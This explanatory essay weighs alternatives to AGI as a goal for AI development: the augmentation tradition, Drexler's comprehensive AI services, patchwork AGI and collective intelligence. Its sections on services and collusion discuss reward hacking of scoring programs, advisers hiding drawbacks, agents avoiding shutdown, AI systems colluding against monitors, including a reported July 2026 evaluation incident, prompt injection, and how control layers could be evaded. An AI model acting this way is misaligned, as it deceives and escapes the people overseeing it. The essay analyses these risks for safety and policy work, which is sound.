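# Goals for AI development other than artificial general intelligence, and their use to policy

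## AGI as a goal and the older alternatives to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, say their purpose is to build one, and people debating AI in public often assume that the field is heading there. Other researchers want the field to aim instead for collections of bounded AI services, technology that helps groups decide and solve problems together, tools designed around the people who use them, or machines that make workers' skills more valuable. When governments fund research, buy software or regulate AI companies, they help some of these goals and hold back others, even if officials don't intend to choose between them.

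### What it means to aim at AGI

A person can expect AGI without wanting it, and can work towards it without knowing when it will come. OpenAI's charter, reported in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018), calls the timeline to AGI uncertain but still commits the company to trying to build it directly. A company can use such a goal to decide whom to hire, where to use its computing power and which results to count as progress. OpenAI still needed forecasts to pursue this goal as the charter describes, because the charter also promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

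AGI remains a goal at OpenAI. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the company's mission and wrote that it wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". But heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the new principles place less emphasis on AGI than the old charter did, and more on who holds power.

What developers pursuing AGI would build depends on how they define it, and the field has not agreed on a definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" suggests agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Developers who took this wording literally would build agents that do whole jobs from start to finish. Because the definition refers to "economically valuable work",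 they would measure progress by counting the occupations in which those agents outperform the people now paid to do them. A program that let an accountant serve twice as many clients would be useful but would not count, because the accountant would still be doing the work.

Small changes in how AGI is defined can change the goal. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits both autonomy and work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's definition alongside OpenAI's, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that only answered questions could meet that definition. Fletcher and Khan point out that such definitions don't specify whether "humans" means the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average. They also cite leaked documents in which Microsoft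 and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a definition that a developer would pursue by building whatever sells.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in 2007, left humans out altogether. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments ("agent" here in the broad sense of anything that acts). Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the formula as

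Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in a set E

where π is the agent, V(μ, π) is how well it does in environment μ, and w(μ) is the weight of that environment in the total. To raise Υ, a developer would train a single agent to succeed in as many different settings as possible. The sum makes sense only if success in one environment and success in another belong on a common scale, which is the assumption that Oldenburg and colleagues single out.

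François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence implies a different goal. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, because developers can achieve a high score on any known task with enough data. His followers would build systems that learn unfamiliar tasks with little preparation, and would test them on puzzles such as those in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. An agent trained at enormous expense on each of a thousand occupations might satisfy OpenAI's charter and still do badly by Chollet's standard.

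These definitions are examples of framing, which means describing what AI is or should become in a way that determines which goals, risks and policies people consider. Oldenburg and colleagues show that researchers with different views of intelligence interpret the same data differently. Larger models improve along smooth curves known as scaling laws. Researchers who regard intelligence as one universal capacity see these curves as movement towards AGI, and tend to favour general-purpose models and pooled scores. Others, who think intelligence consists of many separate capacities, see only progress on particular benchmarks and tend to favour specialised models, each with its own tests. A goal can direct money and people for a long time without being well defined, so AGI can do this even though some critics doubt that it is a meaningful goal.

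### Licklider, Engelbart and the augmentation of people

The main alternative to AGI as a goal is almost as old as the term "artificial intelligence". *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan et al., 2025) recounts that the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 set out to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Four years later, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider instead proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

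Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours, which he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 and knew to be an inadequate sample. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments on the intelligibility of speech into comparable form, and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. A partner that searched, plotted and calculated would therefore save time and also change which questions a scientist could ask. Licklider distinguished this partnership from the large control systems of his day, whose designers had tried to automate everything and kept human operators for the tasks they could not automate.

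He did not expect the partnership to last for ever. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded the distant future to machines alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military problem-solving by themselves before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, turned a similar hope into a research programme. By augmentation he meant increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods, of which the computer was only one part, and he expected a gain in any part to set off gains in the others. In one of his examples, an architect working at a screen about three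 feet on a side sketches a building on a steep hillside. A computer "clerk" redraws the excavation, traces the future occupants through their day to find where they will crowd, and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart proposed to start with tools for programmers, so that each improvement would speed up work on the next.

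By then John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was setting up a laboratory on the other side of Stanford University to build a thinking machine within a decade. The Pentagon paid for both laboratories (Markoff 2024, *Two computer scientists, two visions*). The two camps drifted into separate disciplines. Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, describes an AI field of mathematicians and logicians who used expensive machines to pursue a distant rival to human intelligence. In Grudin's account, researchers in human-computer interaction, a field with roots in psychology, improved products close to widespread use and tested designs on people. The fields competed for money and students, and few researchers worked in both.

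In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu credits people in the augmentation tradition, who wanted machines to complement human abilities, with the computer mouse, hypertext and the internet. He says societies still have to choose between AGI and Licklider's vision. Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had similarly complained that talk of AI blinds the public to the opportunities and difficulties of intelligence augmentation, in an essay that the Computing Community Consortium (2018) summarised.

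### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, whereas augmentation means that the person keeps doing the task and the machine extends what they can do. Which term applies can depend on where the task is taken to begin and end. Engelbart's clerk augmented the architect, but it automated the perspective drawings that a draughtsman might have made for a living. Markoff makes the same point about whole economies when he writes that a technology that multiplies the power of one mind also "foretells a world in which fewer humans are necessary". Anyone who recommends augmentation has to say whose work it extends and what happens to the people who work alongside them.

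Both narrow and general AI can automate work or augment workers. For example, a narrow program can replace a clerk, and a very general program can assist a clerk. Acemoglu treats the choice between AGI and tools as related to, but distinct from, the choice between automating tasks and creating new ones for workers. Companies that pursue AGI also use the older tradition's language. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes people setting direction, making trade-offs and applying judgement, much as Licklider did, but the company also expects AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. What a developer builds and measures is therefore a better guide to its goal than its vocabulary.

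### Three kinds of claim

Proposals about the direction of AI often mix claims about how AI will develop, how it should develop and what governments should do. Each kind of claim needs its own support. A forecast depends on evidence about technology and markets. A view of how AI should develop depends partly on values and partly on evidence about effects on people. A recommendation to governments needs all the support that such a view does, and it also needs an authority able to act and a policy instrument that works.

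Licklider's essay shows that a sound goal can come with a wrong forecast and little guidance on policy. The forecast he borrowed from the Air Force group was wrong, or at least much too early, since machines were still doing little thinking on their own in 1980. His view of what was worth building held up far better, as the mouse and the internet suggest. The essay gave little direction on government policy, which he soon had to make. In 1962 he became director of the office that funded computing research at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI laboratories went on to receive what Grudin calls "extraordinary support" from it, although Licklider himself was not convinced by their vision. Even for him, the goal did not settle which research should be funded. An economist may likewise show convincingly that augmentation would serve workers better than automation, but be wrong to predict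 that firms will choose it.

### AI in late 2026

Licklider's interim may now be ending, and AI companies certainly talk as if it were. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and welcomed the public to "the AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). He did not officially declare that OpenAI had built AGI, as Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) noted the next day. Bauschard, who writes on education, saw a major advance in agency, computer use and rapid learning, but no proof that the model outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's charter. Australian specialists disputed the label in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The change within the year is harder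 to dispute. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported Altman's recollection on 1 December that in January developers did not generally use models to build entire applications. He said start-ups now do in a weekend or an afternoon what would once have felt like years of work. Altman sells the models, and his comparison is an impression rather than a measurement. But it is consistent with OpenAI's decision in September to hold back its own development by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported. A reasonable working assumption is that agents can already do much software work with little direction, that nobody has shown them to be better than people across most of the economy, and that the gap is closing quickly.

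### Four questions for judging a goal

A goal may be attractive and still give an official nothing to do on Monday morning. Four questions bring out the difference:

1. What would developers build if they adopted the goal?
2. How would anyone measure progress towards it?
3. Who would have to act, and by what instrument: a law, a research grant, a purchasing rule, a tax, a company's own commitment?
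4. What remains of the goal if general systems arrive anyway?

AGI as a goal does better on some of these questions than on others. OpenAI's charter is clear about what to build. The goal is weak on measurement, as the dispute over Astra showed. On who should act, OpenAI published an essay on 30 November 2026 proposing that AI companies work to shared standards. A company would have to show sufficient safeguards before its models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI named perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity is far from a measure of economically valuable work. The essay also bears on the fourth question, because it calls for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. A company that has reached AGI needs another goal to determine where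 it should stop.

The fourth question is the hardest for the augmentation tradition, though Licklider could leave it to the distant future. If a machine can do both the clerk's work and the architect's, the case for keeping the architect has to rest on who answers for the building, who earns a living from it, or who decides what is built on the hillside, rather than on her being better at the work.

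## Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler assumed that machines would eventually do every task that people do, and asked whether a single machine would have to do them all. He proposed a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general ability comes from many bounded, task-focused AI services, including services that build new services. Licklider and Engelbart, by contrast, had left most of the thinking to people, because the computers of their day could do so little of it.

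Drexler wrote the report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute between December 2016 and November 2018, as a series of online documents mainly for AI safety researchers. Many of these researchers, such as Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), pictured advanced AI as one agent that improves itself until it has enormous power over the rest of the world, and then pursues whatever goal it has. Drexler agreed that such an agent would be dangerous and that someone might build it, but he argued that no one needs it to get the benefits of advanced AI.

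### Intelligence as a capacity to deliver services

A service, in this model, is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. A self-driving car combines several services, with separate components that perceive the road, plan a path and steer. Drexler reasons that if people value AI systems for what they do, then general intelligence amounts to an open-ended ability to provide new services. A person learns a skill by changing their own brain, but a developer can give a computer system a skill by building a program that has it, without changing whatever builds the program. A pool of AI services that could take any request, build a suitable service, test it and deliver it would therefore be generally intelligent, even if no single program in the pool was.

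Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) are meant to match the abilities of AGI, not to be a weaker alternative. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in CAIS is in effect equivalent to "general" in AGI. Anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something these services could not has to explain why developers could not build the services needed to do it, or could not make them work together.

He also distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The expert could still solve those problems if a drug stopped her from forming new long-term memories. Definitions of AGI differ in the same way, with OpenAI's charter describing competence at work and Chollet describing learning. Learning and competence are hard to separate in people, but software developers routinely train a system and then release a fixed version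 that works without learning anything more.

Training cars centrally and releasing fixed versions of the system has commercial and safety advantages. If N cars send their experience to one training centre, the time needed to collect a given amount of driving falls in proportion to 1/N, and so does each car's share of the training cost. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. Engineers can also test a fixed version on rare and awkward cases before releasing it, and return to an earlier version if it misbehaves, whereas a system that rewrites itself as it works may no longer be the one they tested.

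### Improvement without a self-improving agent

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers tended to imagine a single machine redesigning itself. Drexler gives a different argument for an explosion. If AI gradually automates all human tasks, that will include the parts of AI research and development that people still do, and each advance will speed up the next.

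AI systems can improve AI technology without any of them modifying itself. One program can search for better network designs while a second improves training methods and a third lays out chips, much as separate research groups do now. By 2017 Drexler could cite programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define the search space. He did not expect this kind of progress to be slow, and he warned that failures, abuse and economic disruption might arrive sooner than people expected.

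Drexler distinguishes between taking part in automated research, guiding it and monitoring it. People slow the research down if they take part in each step, but they can set its objectives, watch what it uses and produces, and step in when something looks dangerous without being involved in every step. A laboratory in a race could therefore remove people from the daily work without giving up control of what it releases. This argument depends on basic research having little direct effect on the world until someone turns it into an application. That assumption is reasonable for a program that proposes network designs, but much less so for research agents that can run code and reach other computers.

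In CAIS, agents are products of the services, which can build an agent to drive a car or run a laboratory experiment, give it a fixed job and replace it with a better version next year. Drexler answers two arguments that developers must end up with a general, self-improving agent. The first is that self-improvement would produce one anyway, which he answers with his account of automated research. The second is that such an agent would be too valuable to forgo, and he replies that the services would already provide that value. He still thinks that people will build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many dream of doing so, and he admits that CAIS would make the job easier. He hopes that the rest of the world will by then have equally capable services to defend itself.

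### A bounded task worked through

Drexler's simplest example is language translation, a task that ends when the system has produced the translated text. A very good translator needs to know about chemistry, sport, history and human motives, so the task can use any amount of knowledge about the world. But having this knowledge doesn't give the system a plan for changing the world. Developers also don't have to write a formal definition of translation, because the training data, scoring and resource limits together define the task.

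Engineering design is a harder case, because the service must understand the outside world, make plans and discuss them with people. Bostrom had identified that combination as dangerous in a system that only answers questions, because it might recruit people to act for it. Drexler breaks the work into stages, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical city that wants a footbridge.

1. A conversational service talks to officials and residents, looks at their sketches and turns their wishes into a rough concept.
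2. A further service turns the concept into a specification: the span, the load, the maximum cost, the trees that must stay. It goes back to the officials when a requirement is unclear.
3. Design services propose bridges, simulate them and score them against the specification, over and over. They store useful partial results in a library for later projects.
4. Reviewers, both human and automated, screen the results and compare them with rival designs. The city chooses one and builds it.
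5. Engineers use the experience of the finished bridge to improve the next version of the design service.

Besides money, the budget can limit computing time, memory and unwanted side effects. Developers can penalise all of these when they train and select the services, so a component that works on anything but bridges scores worse than one that does not. Drexler argues that well-optimised components will therefore have no spare capacity for unrelated aims such as world domination. An agent with an open-ended goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whereas a service selected for finishing with few resources has reason to use little and stop.

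The computing budget discourages wasted effort, but it could also reward cheating. A design service that found a way to alter the scoring program would save a great deal of computing time. Drexler relies on other parts of the system to protect against this. Models trained on sources such as news, law and fiction to predict what people approve of would flag proposals that officials are likely to reject. Several design services with different training would compete to propose bridges, and critics would look for faults in each proposal. If one service made its bridge look cheap by assuming gentle winds, a critic would gain by pointing this out.

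The way developers score advice matters as well. An adviser who wants results in the world will try to maximise

P(accepted) × V

where V is the value of the design if the city builds it. Say that design A is worth 10 and has a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, while design B is worth 6 and has a 90 per cent chance. The adviser scores 3 for A and 5.4 for B, and so recommends the worse bridge. It could do better still by hiding A's drawbacks until the chance of acceptance rose to 90 per cent, for a score of 9. Drexler would have developers score the advice on V alone, on the condition that the city takes it. A then scores 10 and B scores 6, however officials happen to feel, and hiding the drawbacks gains nothing. His point is that the value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how likely the action is.

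However, customers also choose between advisers, and Drexler concedes that if suppliers succeed by attracting demand, the most appealing advice may prevail over the best. A supplier that trained its design service on customers' ratings would unintentionally make acceptance part of the score again.

Even if the machine's advice is honest, the city might eventually let it decide. Drexler thinks the pressure to do so is strong in missile defence and high-speed trading, where a slow decision loses, but weaker in strategy, where people have more time and mistakes do more harm. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and that senior officials rarely give up authority voluntarily. This is plausible for heads of government but less convincing for the thousands of mid-level decisions made below them, where approving the top option soon becomes a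 habit and where, according to a common argument, competition pushes firms to turn their tools into agents.

### Which parts describe and which prescribe

Drexler openly presents the model as both a description of how people were already developing AI and a recommendation that they deliberately keep to the same pattern as their systems become more powerful.

| Part of the model | Description | Prescription |
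|---|---|---|
| Research | Developers automate AI research piece by piece | Keep people guiding and monitoring it from outside |
| Learning | Developers train systems, then release fixed versions | Test each version before release and upgrade it centrally |
| Structure | Complex products combine specialised components | Build from separate parts that engineers can test |
| Checking | Engineers compare proposals and attack their own designs | Give proposers and critics different knowledge and opposed objectives |
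| Agents | Agents are one product among many | Give them bounded tasks and avoid open-ended self-modification |

He calls the agreement between the two columns fortunate, because developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they already do. The agreement also makes the prescriptions depend on the descriptions. If firms stopped building from separate parts because a single large system was cheaper, the advice to use separate parts might still be good, but following it would cost more, and someone would have to pay the difference or require firms to follow it.

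### What language models did to the model

In his 2019 report, Drexler asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, when researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. He expected developers to train systems for conversation and driving separately, and wrote that an efficient translation program would never plan a vehicle's path. A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Within a few years, people were using single models of this kind, now usually called foundation models, to translate, write code, answer medical questions and chat.

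General-purpose language models partly refute Drexler's account. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he accepted that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that one general technology could supply many of them. He also accepted that language models weakened, though in his view not decisively, his claim that an all-purpose agent would be more complicated to build than specialised services. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought. It worried him that a language model could readily play the part of a dangerous agent if someone prompted it to. But he thought that the services model still fitted. A general model makes specialisation easier, because developers can give it a narrow role with a prompt or some further training.

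That reply preserves the comprehensive AI services model's account of how AI is organised but weakens its case for safety. In 2019, part of the reason for trusting a translation service was that it could do nothing else. Developers were expected to save money by stripping out every ability the task did not need. But training a model on almost everything turned out to be the best way to get a good translator, and it produced the other abilities too. A service built on such a model is narrow because of its instructions, the tools it can reach and the people or programs watching it. If these fail, the service could do things that a system capable only of translation could not.

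Drexler has since become more confident. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), which sums up 27 articles written over two years, he describes intelligence as a resource rather than an entity and claims that AI development has moved in the direction he anticipated. He says that systems with many components now dominate, and that much of the work lies in coordinating the components. He cites a February 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly come from compound systems. He considers the products that companies call "agentic" to be mostly workflows that organise task-focused behaviour. He wrote the essay in this way too. Anthropic's Claude extracted the core of the series, and he directed and edited the drafts.

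He is right that a modern AI product is seldom one model on its own. A coding agent may search documents, run tests and call on other models to check its work. But an AGI developer would build that too. One general model could direct a hundred tools towards an open-ended goal, and the result would fully fit the Berkeley statement's description of a compound system. The number of components therefore doesn't show whether the services model is winning. Better evidence would be whether the work has a defined end, whether the system keeps changing itself while it runs, and who chooses between plans. On those points, not all the companies are moving towards Drexler's model. OpenAI's charter still describes highly autonomous systems, and customers make fewer of the intermediate choices as they hand more of a job to an agent from start to finish.

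*Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains the prescriptive half more clearly than the 2019 report did, by comparing AI services with human institutions. In an institution, competing teams draw up plans, leaders choose between them, units carry out defined tasks within a budget, and monitors report problems so that the leaders can revise the plan. Such organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon, although nobody in them understood everything. Drexler wants AI systems in all of these roles, with people making the choices. He thinks that bounded assignments remove the usual difficulty of correcting an AI system that resists changes to its goal, because the plan already provides for its own revision. Institutions also fail, often because the monitors depend on the people they monitor, and the comparison doesn't show how often AI services organised this way would work.

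### A patchwork that nobody planned

Drexler's services have designers, but *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if a similar system comes about without any. The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely can. They argue that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, even though no single agent has it. They call the result patchwork AGI and name Drexler's model as a forerunner.

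Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A assembles the report. The group can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. With enough agents with different skills, and a way for each to find the others, the group may become able to do as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

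Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favor networks of specialized AI agents. The best general model is an expensive way to do most jobs, so businesses will often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Developers also give their models instructions and tools suited to one field, which may make them worse at others. Shared protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent let these specialists use common tools and exchange work. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it if connecting them becomes nearly free. The network might gain general ability gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up tasks.

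One of the paper's premises quickly became outdated. The paper said that no single agent came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the software tasks an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time take a person at least 16 hours. A single system may still reach general ability before a network does. The paper's argument from cost is less affected, because even a fully general model would be needlessly expensive for tasks such as sorting invoices. Powerful general agents that trade and cooperate with one another would also need much the same oversight as a patchwork of narrower systems.

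A patchwork would also be hard to recognise because, unlike a single model, a network has no release before which a company could test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters in records of which agents work together. People might be part of such a group, doing narrow or physical jobs for it. If the agents set the objectives and people only carried out errands, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

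### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Most methods for making AI safe apply to one model at a time. Developers train the model on human preferences, inspect its reasoning and test how it behaves. Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons why models that each pass these checks might still do harm as a group. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without exchanging messages. An agent that stores too many near-duplicate summaries in a shared database makes searches slower and less accurate for every other agent, although each summary is harmless on its own. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page that one agent reads and treats as trustworthy. When something goes wrong, the decision behind it may have passed through too many agents for anyone to tell who made it.

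These harms come from how agents interact, so the proposal is to regulate their interactions. Agents would deal with one another inside a controlled market, separated by barriers from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Information would enter through approved channels, and a person would check consequential outputs before they took effect. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legally identified owner. Before an agent accepted a high-stakes task, its owner would deposit a bond, which would be forfeited if the agent was found to be malicious or negligent.

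One proposal for the cluttered database is a fee that rises with the similarity between a new entry and what the database already holds. An agent would pay much more to add text that is 95 per cent redundant than to add new, verifiable information. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the cost that an action imposes on others. Small charges on every interaction might also discourage agents from flooding each other with offers. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, would slow or stop activity when transactions suddenly multiplied or one group began to hoard computing power.

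The market rules are one of four layers of protection, combined in the hope that they will not all fail for the same reason. Another layer would require individual agents to meet minimum standards before entering the market and allow authorised overseers to stop them. Stopping an agent may achieve little if it has already passed its work to other agents, so the overseers would need a record of everything it had delegated. A monitoring layer would track signs of systemic risk as they appeared. Trained and certified human overseers would have the power to intervene, while testers continually attacked the system and investigators traced failures to their causes. Regulation would form the outermost layer.

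Tomašev and colleagues think that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers can see transactions between agents more easily than they can read the inside of a model. They also acknowledge several difficulties. The market is valuable only if agents can affect the real world, and every channel that lets them do so also gives them a way to escape. Capable agents could manipulate the human checkers or give them more decisions than anyone can read. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers will pay more for a certified agent. The design is detailed but has little evidence behind it so far, and Tomašev and colleagues want people to build prototypes, starting with narrow uses, to find out which designs work.

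### Would the services collude?

Drexler's designs that use AI proposers and critics depend on the critics assessing proposals honestly. If the critics secretly colluded with the proposers, officials would be choosing among options that the systems had rigged. Drexler devoted a chapter to this risk and concluded that designers can readily avoid it by how they arrange the systems, even though individual systems might be untrustworthy and might try to deceive.

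Drexler argued that collusion is easy among a few similar actors who deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do and can succeed without everyone's help. He therefore recommended using many systems with different training and opposed objectives, arranged so that one honest critic can spoil a deception. Each system should start every problem without memory of the last one and should know only what its own task requires. He pointed out that developers have other reasons to do most of this, since rival proposals and varied critics also improve the answers. He agreed with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that people who expect AI systems to collude robustly were relying on unstated assumptions.

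A group of critics is much more likely to expose a bad design if the critics differ from one another. Suppose, in an example that is not Drexler's, that each of ten critics has an even chance of exposing the design. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten miss the problem or fail to report it is ½ to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. If the ten are copies that always judge alike, the chance is one in two, and adding a hundred more copies would not reduce it.

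The market tends to supply copies of the same model. Only a few companies train the largest models, and a firm that needs a proposer and a critic can easily use one model for both with different instructions. Tomašev and colleagues list it as an advantage of digital agents that they may be copies of a single model, which makes conflict within a group less likely. This is a disadvantage for anyone relying on that conflict. Different prompts and further training add some variety, as Drexler has said of language models, but this can't be assumed to make the copies independent.

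The two proposals also conflict on memory. Drexler wants systems that interact once and keep no record of each other. The market in *Distributional AGI Safety* gives agents lasting identities and reputations, so that overseers can trace harm and exclude offenders. But lasting identities also let agents recognise old partners and return favours, which are among the conditions that Drexler warns about. Tomašev and colleagues would search the transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as circular payments, and would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents. That might catch crude schemes, but it would be less useful against the pricing algorithms, which leave no messages or payments to find.

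Then, in July 2026, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated against their instructions. METR, which investigated, reported that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. The incident shows that AI systems can cooperate against their operators' wishes in practice, and the large number of agents did not prevent it. Drexler had never relied on numbers alone. He wanted collusion to require many actors and to fail if any of them refused to join. If some agents can go ahead without the rest, adding more agents only increases the number that might join them.

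The July evaluation is weaker evidence about services that someone has deliberately set against each other. The agents came from one developer and took part in one evaluation, which is closer to the conditions that Drexler associates with collusion than to the ones he recommends. OpenAI was not running a design service in which critics are scored on exposing proposers, so we can't infer from the evaluation how such a service would have behaved. A fair test would use different developers' models in opposed roles, give some of them a reason to cheat together, and count how often the others reported the cheating.

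The incident does count against an assumption underlying the whole argument of Drexler's chapter, that developers can control what information reaches each system. The systems were supposed to be isolated but were not, even at a leading company that was presumably trying to isolate them. It is therefore too strong to say that collusion can be "readily avoided". Designers may well be able to make it difficult, provided that they pay for models that really differ and for barriers that hold when agents look for a way round them. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to economise on both.

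### What governments would have to do

In 2019 the services model required very little of governments. Drexler recommended that researchers together develop interim safety guidelines that would record existing good practice and place little burden on anyone. He could propose such light measures because he judged that AI research at the time posed no catastrophic risk. Few people would now say that of the most capable systems, and OpenAI has paused its own training and evaluation for safety work. Guidelines that describe what good developers already do also don't constrain other developers.

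Drexler left open how the industry should be structured. Governments might prefer to see strong AI capabilities concentrated in a few places, where they are easier to control, or to see complementary capabilities divided between organisations, so that each depends on the others and can see what they are doing. CAIS is compatible with either policy, so an official who accepted the whole model would still have to choose between them. The two would lead to very different decisions about mergers, licences and public research money.

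Drexler's largest demand is that the world prepare defences before somebody builds dangerous agents, which he expects to happen eventually. AI systems would compete to devise attacks and protections. Security services would put the best protections in place and watch untrusted actors closely enough to put a limit on the physical threat each could pose. Only states, or something very like them, could do this. Drexler admits that it raises questions about constitutional order that he does not try to answer.

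*Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further into relations between states. It describes how rival governments could show each other selected information, through tools such as automated redaction and access that needs several parties' permission, so that each could confirm that the other was not about to attack. They could also use AI to build defences that make attacking pointless. Drexler doesn't expect leaders to adopt this now, but he wants analysts and planners to work out the options in advance so that these are ready when events change leaders' minds. This is sensible work for a planning department, but it doesn't include any measures for a legislature to vote on.

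Tomašev and colleagues come closest to proposing a legislative programme. Their regulatory layer includes legal liability for harm that many agents cause together, compliance standards, insurance with premiums that reflect risk, taxes on dangerous accumulations of computing power, and international coordination. The rule that every agent must have a legally identified owner could go into a statute almost as it stands. Lawmakers would still have to decide which agents must enter the controlled market, because its rules bind only the agents inside it, and a company whose agents work faster without checks has a strong incentive to stay out.

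Governments could apply parts of the comprehensive AI services model sooner, as customers. A city that wants a footbridge could require in its contract that the supplier use a fixed version of the software, stay within a set computing budget, use one developer's model to produce designs and another's to criticize them, and leave the choice of design to a named official. The city could do this without a new law, but it would need a procurement officer who knew what to ask for and a council willing to pay for the second model.

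## The 2021 argument for collective intelligence in "How AI Fails Us"

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) rejected the goal of building machines that can take over every human task, an outcome Drexler expected and wanted to reach safely. They argued that intelligence belongs to groups and institutions more than to individuals, so researchers trying to build a machine that thinks by itself misunderstand what they are copying. They also argued that the attempt wastes money and gives a few engineers too much power, and they wanted funders to support technology that helps large numbers of people work and decide together.

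The seven authors include the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Michael Jordan and the sociologist James Evans. Some of them worked for Microsoft, which was funding OpenAI. The seven acknowledge that they disagree about many things and prefer different research programmes. They are clearer about what is wrong with AI than about what should replace it.

### "Actually existing AI"

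"How AI Fails Us" criticizes what it calls "actually existing AI", a term modeled on "actually existing socialism", which distinguishes real socialist states from the socialist ideal. The term covers AI as companies fund, build and control it, and the vision behind it of autonomous machines that match and then surpass people, both at particular tasks and in general ability. To avoid attacking a caricature, the paper quotes the stated goals of three laboratories: the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, Demis Hassabis's goal at DeepMind to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and Yann LeCun's goal at Facebook AI Research of "human-level AI".

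Siddarth and colleagues find three commitments in these statements and in what the laboratories do. The first is competition with humans, in which developers measure progress by whether a machine equals or beats people. The second is autonomy, the idea that the machine should work without human input or oversight. The third is centralisation, in which a small group of engineers directs a great deal of money and makes decisions for everyone else.

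"How AI Fails Us" gives two reasons for not simply attacking AGI. The term describes an end state, and its authors wanted to criticise what companies were already doing and spending. Many of them also thought AGI too poorly defined to be worth opposing, and feared that opposing it would make it look like a meaningful goal. An advantage of this choice is that their argument doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive or whether it is possible.

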